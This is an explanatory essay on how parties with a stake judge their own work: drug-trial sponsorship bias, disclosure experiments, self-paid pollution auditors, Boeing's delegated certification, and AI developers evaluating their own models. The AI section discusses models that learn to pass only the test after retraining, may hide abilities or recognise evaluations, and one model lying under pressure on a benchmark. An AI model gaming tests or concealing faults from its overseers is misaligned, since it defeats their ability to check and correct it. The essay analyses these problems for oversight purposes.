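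Reviewers usually judge a trial's quality with a checklist. They ask whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the assignments from the people enrolling patients, kept track of every patient and reported all the outcomes they had planned to measure. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on these points, but sponsored studies did better on *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. Someone who relied on the checklist would therefore have trusted the sponsored studies at least as much as the others.

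The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with the studies' own results (a ratio of 0.83). A careful reader can correct for that by relying on the numbers instead of the summary, but bias in the numbers themselves is harder to correct.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

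### The same drugs with different sponsors

A company could get better results without bias by paying only for trials of promising drugs. It could also make a mediocre drug look good by testing it against a weak competitor. Oostrom found that companies do both, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials exaggerates the bias within each trial.

Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs that had different funders. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them, but it did better in only one of three trials with other funders. Three trials are too few to prove much, so Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She measured how far each drug outperformed the placebo, or the weakest drug in the trial if there was no placebo. A drug's advantage was larger when its maker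 sponsored the trial, by 49 percent of the average advantage.

Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine illustrate the size of this effect. In trials sponsored by its maker, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31 percent on a placebo, a difference of 16 points. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a difference of two points.

The drugs were the same, so companies can't have produced this difference by picking better ones. Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, and early results are sometimes favourable by chance, but allowing for the drug's age reduced the effect only modestly. The effect was larger when Oostrom looked only at industry-funded trials, where rival companies might each run a trial that favoured their own drug.

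Sponsors might get these results by choosing favourable doses or patients. The features Oostrom could measure, such as dose, trial length and the patients' age and severity of illness, explained only about 4 percent of the effect, though her estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much larger share. She also describes a case in which the choice of patients may have mattered. In 1996, a review of earlier trials found that the herbal remedy St. John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. A critic objected that the patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's keenest supporters did not claim it helped such people, so the trial's finding could be true without contradicting the review's.

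### Missing trials and advance registration

Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to unpublished trials. She found 77 of them and saw that sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. This link was weak for drugs without a sponsor in the trial.

Adding the 77 trials to her sample reduced the effect by 20 percent, but many more must be missing. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials that researchers registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 percent had results in her data. If three more trials were missing for every one she had, and they resembled the unpublished trials she had found, including them all would remove about 90 percent of the effect. This rough calculation suggests that the published trials could mislead doctors as a group even if most are individually accurate.

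Registering trials in advance helps because outsiders can then see how many there were. A doctor who finds ten registered trials of a drug and three published ones knows to ask about the other seven. The sponsorship effect shrank after leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and it was smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones. Registration may not be the only cause of the decline, since the United States also passed a law in 2007 requiring companies to report results, and attitudes to secrecy were changing.

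Registration works less well if nobody enforces it. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the 2007 law complied with it, and a 2020 report that the authorities had never imposed a fine. Even when a trial is registered, the sponsor chooses the plan. Among the most cited recent trials, results favoured the sponsor about as often when readers could see the full plan as when they could not.

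### Blinding

Unlike registration, blinding keeps a judge from knowing which answer would suit her. A doctor who wants the sponsor's drug to win can't give its patients better scores if she doesn't know which patients are taking it. Blinding doesn't stop the company from withholding a trial's results once it learns them.

All the trials in Oostrom's sample were supposed to blind both patients and doctors, but doctors may also guess which drug a patient is taking from side effects such as a dry mouth or sudden weight gain. A psychiatrist usually measures depression by watching a patient and filling in a scale, which leaves room for judgement. A researcher writing in ProMarket found that sponsorship bias was larger for drugs with more distinctive side effects, and concluded that sponsorship influences the doctors who oversee trials.

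This is a correlation, and drugs with distinctive side effects may differ from others in other ways. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that missing trials account for nearly all the bias, although that estimate is imprecise enough to allow for some influence on doctors. If the finding is right, a reviewer using a checklist can give a trial full marks for blinding even when its doctors have a good idea which patients are taking the sponsor's drug. Researchers could check this by asking the doctors to guess which treatment each patient is getting.

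### Opponents who design a test together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. They do not have to be impartial, because each side has a reason to object to a test that favours the other, and neither side can easily reject the result afterwards.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it on his own research. He had found in 2010 that people's everyday happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. The two men reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and reported in 2023 that each had been partly right, because happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

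One success does not show how often the method works. The method also needs an opponent with enough skill and access to spot an unfair test. A drug company's rival might have both, but a patient would not. The rival might also share the company's interest in hiding a side effect that both their drugs cause.

### Telling people about the conflict

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure costs little and lets everyone keep their job. In principle, a patient who learns that a company is paying her doctor can give the doctor's advice less weight. However, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave people worse off.

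Cain describes the experiment fully in his doctoral thesis. He and his colleagues asked students to estimate the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, and paid them for accuracy. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in half of those sessions the estimator was told this in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. The advisers were also paid for the accuracy of their own private estimates.

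| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by estimators | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. The gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses grew by about $2.50, but the advice had gone up by $4. Estimators made larger errors and earned less money, although the difference in earnings fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

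These figures are a little hard to interpret because everyone tended to underestimate the value of the jars. Inflated advice sometimes brought guesses closer to the true value by accident, which is why a hidden conflict seems to have done no harm. Cain therefore also measured errors against the average private estimate of advisers who had no conflict. By that measure, the estimators' average error was $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with a hidden one and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

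Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate. They may also have felt that misleading people was fair once those people had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both mechanisms.

Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after suggesting an answer 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

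Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. A doctor with a research grant probably believes her own advice, and her patient has no reason to think she is lying. But Cain is defending his own earlier findings, and the coin-jar setup was also unrealistic, because the advisers were anonymous strangers with no patients to lose and no professional rules to follow.

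Evidence on the effects of disclosure in medical practice is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of laws that make companies or doctors disclose payments. After Massachusetts passed one, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. They cut back on both branded and generic drugs, so it is unclear whether they were correcting a bias towards the companies' products or just prescribing less. A federal law of 2012 hardly changed average payments, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, doctors who had been receiving more than $100 got more, while those who had been receiving less got even less, perhaps because publicity embarrassed the doctors with the least at stake.

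A listener can use an adviser's disclosure of a stake well only if she knows how much such a stake changes the advice. Oostrom's method estimates this effect for drug trials, but she would need an estimate for advisers who know they have disclosed their stake.

### Factories that hired their own inspectors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

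*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking the measurements properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping some of the work. Louis Berger did something similar when it cut its price for reviewing FIGG's bridge and left the joints out of its review.

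With the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
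4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of the plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and that 73 percent of the plants were in a narrow band just under it. The engineers found that only 41 percent met the limit and 19 percent were in that band. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent.

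These figures also show roughly how informative an auditor's report was. Under the old system, about 44 percent of the engineers' readings were over the limit, but only about 16 percent of the auditors' were. Even if auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was within it, they must have passed about 65 percent of the readings that were over. They were therefore at most about 1.5 times as likely to report "within the limit" when that was true as when it was false. Under the new system, the same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.

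Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The same firms behaved differently when a plant could no longer dismiss them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

It is less clear that these changes would cure the sincere bias that laboratory experiments have found in auditors. A firm that reports readings it never took presumably knows it is doing so, and a second measurement can expose it. But an accountant who has persuaded herself that a generous valuation is right may not know she is biased, and a second accountant could check the valuation only by making her own judgement.

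About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and reducing their influence lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More honest audits would probably have achieved little if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

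Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most, though it offers some clues. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers rechecked their work there. Rotation and the threat of losing a certificate were already part of the old system and had not prevented the false reports.

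The parts probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would get more work, even with some rechecking. If auditors earned a generous fee but nobody checked their readings, a plant could bribe them for a better report. If someone else chose the auditors but the fee was too low to cover taking the measurements, they would have to invent them. A permanent scheme would also need funding. The researchers raised the central fund for the experiment, but a regulator could collect the same fees from the plants, as long as the plants had no say in who received them.

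### Who pays for a credit rating

Companies that issue bonds often pay a rating agency to assess how likely they are to repay. Some agencies charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

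Strobl and Xia, like Oostrom, compared judgments of the same thing that were paid for by different parties. The agencies might have used different methods, but that alone would not obviously make the gap between their ratings grow with the amount of business at stake. Investors have interests too, since someone who already owns a bond would rather not see its rating fall.

Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's surveillance team, which did not issue the ratings, judged the debt more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency could apparently see the problem.

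In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would collect their fees upfront. That stops an issuer from refusing to pay for a rating it dislikes, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. As of their 2013 study, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

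The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Good Morning America reported that the FAA delegates part of this work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required. Boeing employees called authorized representatives confirmed on the FAA's behalf that systems and designs met its requirements, while Boeing continued to pay them.

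The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. New software on the plane, called MCAS, could push the nose down without any action by the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the plane met the air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

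The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

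In 2013, Boeing staff decided not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because doing so might increase costs, scrutiny and pilot training. A representative agreed. In 2016, a representative asked colleagues about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data, the two problems that later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

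The committee accepts that not all of these silences broke the rules. That makes the case more troubling, because the FAA could miss vital information even when its representatives followed them. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, which had no reason to exaggerate the problem, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

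Giving the decisions back to the FAA would not have fully solved the problem, because officials can come to treat Boeing's deadlines as their own even if they own no shares in the company and receive no salary from it. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 percent of those who replied thought the agency delegated too much, and 49 percent believed nobody would address safety concerns.

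The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The report also covers only one aircraft, which failed badly. Measuring the reliability of delegated certification would require a comparison with similar designs that the FAA had checked itself, which the report doesn't make. It does show how and where information stopped being passed on within the company.

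The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The Act also penalises supervisors who interfere with manufacturers' employees acting for the FAA, though the manufacturers still pay those employees.

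## AI developers judging their own models

Frontier AI developers write the rules on when a model is too dangerous to release, test their own models against those rules, and decide whether to release the models. Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX on behalf of a regulator that could have refused to certify it, but frontier developers have mostly had no such regulator.

### From threshold to release

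Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) divides the work between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a separate body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission.

| Step | Who does it | How the company is a party |
|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them. The board approves them after consulting the Trust. | It has a stake, because a low threshold brings costly safeguards sooner. |
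| Test the model | Mostly the company's own experts | It has a stake, and its own work is under test. |
| Write the risk report | The same experts, with comments from colleagues and usually some outsiders | It also starts to have a position to defend. |
| Approve the report and any release plans | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | It is a party in all three senses. |
| Review the decision | The board and the Trust, usually after the approval | The board has a stake, and its executives have already taken a position. |

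Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a risk report themselves only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The company publishes a system card with each new model but a full risk report only every three to six months, so it can release a model between reports.

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, decides what the policy's wording means and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Vermeule described government agencies that combine similar jobs. Staff can complain to someone else instead, and complaints about the officer must go to a board member. At least 200 employees also see each risk report in full, which gives the company some internal critics, though they would be criticising their own employer.

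A company that sets a threshold long before any model comes near it has a stake but no finished product to defend. However, thresholds can change as models approach them. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The July version requires overall progress to speed up dramatically, so steady progress doesn't meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic's reason was that a steady trend may well continue without accelerating. That argument is sensible, but Anthropic accepted it while its own models were approaching the threshold.

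In 2024, Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that preset tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A drug company could make much the same argument against registering its trials.

According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework have a similar structure. In OpenAI's April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. In Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, one of the company's own governance bodies must accept the safety argument before a model that has reached a critical level goes into general release.

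### The case for letting developers judge

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They can test unfinished versions, switch off safeguards to see what a model can do without them, and check what data it was trained on. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for companies to keep their safety promises, accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting developers lead, since regulators could not keep pace. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for officials to set the best standards.

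Some details are also dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might itself help someone make one. Anthropic's policy lets the company remove such material from its public reports. But the danger of publishing it doesn't justify withholding it from everyone, and the same policy provides for outside reviewers who see almost everything.

Secrecy also makes it harder for readers to judge what developers disclose. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

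Finally, a developer whose model caused a disaster could expect lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws, which gives it a reason to judge the model accurately even when that is inconvenient. FIGG had the same incentive and still misjudged its bridge. The incentive is also weaker for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has, however many people it harms.

None of these advantages removes the bias that comes from having a stake in the outcome. Access and expertise can also help a developer find respectable arguments for releasing a model. The need for speed comes partly from competition, which is also a reason to doubt the developer's verdict.

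### Pressure to find nothing

Under the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, an unwelcome test result could have severely delayed the company's work. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. For the most capable models, those safeguards would probably have had to stop thieves backed by foreign governments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the work on its replacement, saw no way to achieve that in time without drastically slowing or stopping development, perhaps for years.

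Gallagher reports that Karnofsky, in an account he published that month, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He felt similar pressure to declare that the company's safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

The description of the pressure is credible partly because it hurts Anthropic by casting doubt on verdicts the company had already published. But it is not purely an admission against interest, because it also supported a change that Karnofsky had been urging for about a year. His belief that the pressure did no damage is weaker evidence, because he was under that pressure himself and people who look for bias in themselves seldom find it. It would help to know whether outsiders with the same test results would have reached the same verdicts.

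One decision counts in the company's favour. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping people make weapons was low. Nine months later, by Karnofsky's account, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. So the company had acted on doubt alone, and a judge determined to find no problem would not have done that. But it could provide those safeguards and carry on. The pressure Karnofsky described was greatest where the policy required safeguards that nobody knew how to provide.

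### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's new policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and reduced the pressure by making an unfavourable verdict less costly. GovAI identifies these main changes:

- Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.
- Protection against theft by governments became a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.
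- A threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher disappeared, leaving only a much higher one.
- Anthropic began to publish risk reports, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals that are public but not binding.

The company kept the safeguards it already had. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

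GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They pointed out that a clause in the old one let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. If Anthropic had kept its promise and then used the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. The researchers thought it better for the company to be honest about a promise it was unlikely to keep. But they also expected a report admitting unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a pause would have. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher and predicts that many people will now expect some effort from Anthropic but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

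Both reactions seem reasonable. A developer can admit danger more easily when doing so has few consequences for it, but such an admission also protects people less. Similarly, Gujarat's more honest pollution audits would have achieved little without a regulator prepared to act on them.

In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. Under the old policy, such a finding could have forced a halt. The announcement fits Karnofsky's view that the old consequences had discouraged honest verdicts, although one early case is weak evidence.

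It was also not clearly against the company's interest. Companies that hide important risks from investors can face lawsuits, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated a day earlier, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent, as Zinner notes, but the difference could affect whether an outside review is required. Anthropic's policy automatically requires one only if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company has concluded is over the threshold, so a finding about future models does not seem to trigger it. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

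### When a company interprets its own rule

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the standard the framework requires.

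OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also work by itself for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

If OpenAI is right about what it meant, the safeguards depend on an ability that it can't reliably measure, so someone has to decide what to do when no one knows whether a model has that ability. OpenAI treated the lack of proof that the model had it as enough to proceed, while a stricter judge would have required proof that the model lacked it. OpenAI could have settled this in the framework before it had a model to sell, when it would have been easier to choose a rule without knowing which answer would suit the company.

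In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI defended the release by saying that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This argument has some merit, since a programmer may have little use for a model's answers to the kinds of question in MASK. But Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it only talks, and she mentions no exception for coding when she describes the limit. xAI could have written such an exception into the framework a week earlier if it had always intended one.

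xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49 percent. Such a narrow pass recalls the factories in Gujarat whose auditors placed them just under the pollution limit, although a single score can fall there by chance. It is also weak evidence that the model is really within the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone can easily move a score by three points either way.

Google's dispute was about whether it had a new model. On February 12, 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". When Gallagher's group asked about them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that its further evaluations had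 confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a document of its own. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would explain the jump in scores, though the timing doesn't prove it.

These cases show a weakness in rules that a party both writes and applies. In each one, the company had an interpretation of its rules that allowed the release, and nobody outside the company could impose a different one before customers got the model. The cases can't be used to estimate how often developers keep their word, because Gallagher's group looks for broken promises.

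### What an internal red team can show

When a red team gets past a model's safeguards, it shows that they can fail, and it hardly matters who pays the team. A failure to get past them is harder to interpret, because the safeguards may still have weaknesses the team didn't find.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 separate attempts to get a model to explain how to make a weapon, and all of them fail. With the usual 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million attempts by the public would succeed about 3,000 times. This calculation also assumes that the public would try the same kinds of trick as the team, and some attackers will think of others.

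Insiders know how the safeguards work and can attack them before anyone else has access. They can also get faults fixed quickly. But they may share their colleagues' assumptions about where an attack would come from.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an attempt to measure how well the company's own red-teaming finds ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of matching or beating all the hundreds of people who had taken part in its *bug bounty*, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April 20 to September 11. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

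This is much better than asking the red team whether it did a good job, because the outsiders' discoveries give the company something to check the team's findings against. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. The standard was whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for discretion about, for example, whether one serious weakness counts for more than five minor ones.

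A comparison like this could also be used to estimate roughly how many weaknesses both sides missed. Suppose insiders find 40 weaknesses and outsiders find 30, with 20 on both lists. The insiders have found two-thirds of what the outsiders found. If they have also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both sides tend to think of the same tricks, because their lists will then overlap more than they would by chance.

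When a company tests its own model for a dangerous ability, a lazy attempt to bring out that ability will probably fail, which gives the company the result it wants. Early versions of Anthropic's policy included specific requirements, such as using 1 percent of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities. In 2024 the company replaced some of these with a general duty to match the efforts expected of real attackers. The general duty can adapt to new methods, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has complied.

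### Retraining until the model passes

If a model fails a safety test, its developer will usually retrain it and test it again. One objection is that if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes, it was always going to pass, so the result is no evidence that the model is safe. This objection applies even if the developer is honest.

A hypothetical example shows how far this is right. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a serious fault. A test catches nine in ten of the faulty models and passes all the sound ones, so 45 fail. Retraining repairs 30 of those, but the other 15 learn only to behave well on the test. The developer may then give all 100 models a new test, which again catches nine in ten of the faulty ones.

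| | Sound models that pass | Faulty models that pass | Chance that a passing model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no retraining | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Retraining until every model passes | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| A fresh test after retraining | 80 | 2 | 98% |

The objection is correct that a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 after retraining, because every model then passes the original test. But retraining has also increased the number of sound models from 50 to 80. An outsider should be 80 percent confident in a model because of what she knows about the repairs, and the pass adds nothing. If retraining had repaired only five of the 45, she should be only 55 percent confident, yet the company could publish the same test results.

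Retesting a model after fixing a failure is like ordinary engineering when the developer understands what caused the failure and fixes it. A bridge designer whose calculations show a weak joint also strengthens it and calculates again, and the second calculation is still useful. The comparison fails when the developer simply rewards the model for better answers. A bridge can't adapt to the designer's calculations, but a model can learn to give better answers only in situations like the test.

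A more convincing reply is to keep some tests back, as in the last row of the table. This works only if the developer never trains the model on those tests and a hidden fault would show up in them. If the model fails them and the developer retrains it until it passes, the problem returns. If the developer published the number of retraining rounds, outsiders could better judge how much a final pass is worth.

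Developers can also offer evidence that doesn't come from the model's test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in a way it has failed to notice. The argument is based partly on Anthropic's assessment of the models' behaviour. It also draws on the company's experience with earlier models and with training processes it deliberately designed to go wrong, and on how it trained the models in question.

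Two of these four lines of argument show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Weaker pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, as when two doctors independently recommend the same dose, but they provide much less support if one mistake could undermine them all. For example, the behavioural tests and the comparison with earlier models would both be misleading if the models had long been better at hiding their faults than anyone realised. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

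The experiments with bad training let AI developers estimate their own error rate, which few parties to a dispute can do. A company can build a fault into a model, give the model to staff who don't know what the fault is, and see whether they find it. If staff miss three in ten planted faults, the company can estimate that its checks would pass a bad model about 30% of the time. That estimate will be too low if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones.

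### Verdicts that cost the company something

Developers also sometimes decide against themselves. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it had also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models.

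Anthropic's decisions to hold back models, like other admissions against interest, are good evidence of a problem. They also make its favourable verdicts a little more informative. If a developer released every model it built, a release would be no evidence of safety. If it held back half of its unsafe models and none of its safe ones, a release would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety. But outsiders can't work out Anthropic's real ratio from the few cases in which it held back a model, because they don't know how many it should have held back.

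It is also hard to say how much Anthropic gave up by making these decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see the original schedule. The delay was also partly meant to protect the company's *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, which Anthropic would have a commercial reason to do even if it cared nothing about safety.

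Caution can also bring rewards. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes respond to such practices too. Anthropic here is like the car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't right for them and earns more from the rest. His frankness is real, but it doesn't show what he would do if the truth threatened his whole business. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choices in ways that are not obvious.

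### What the staff think

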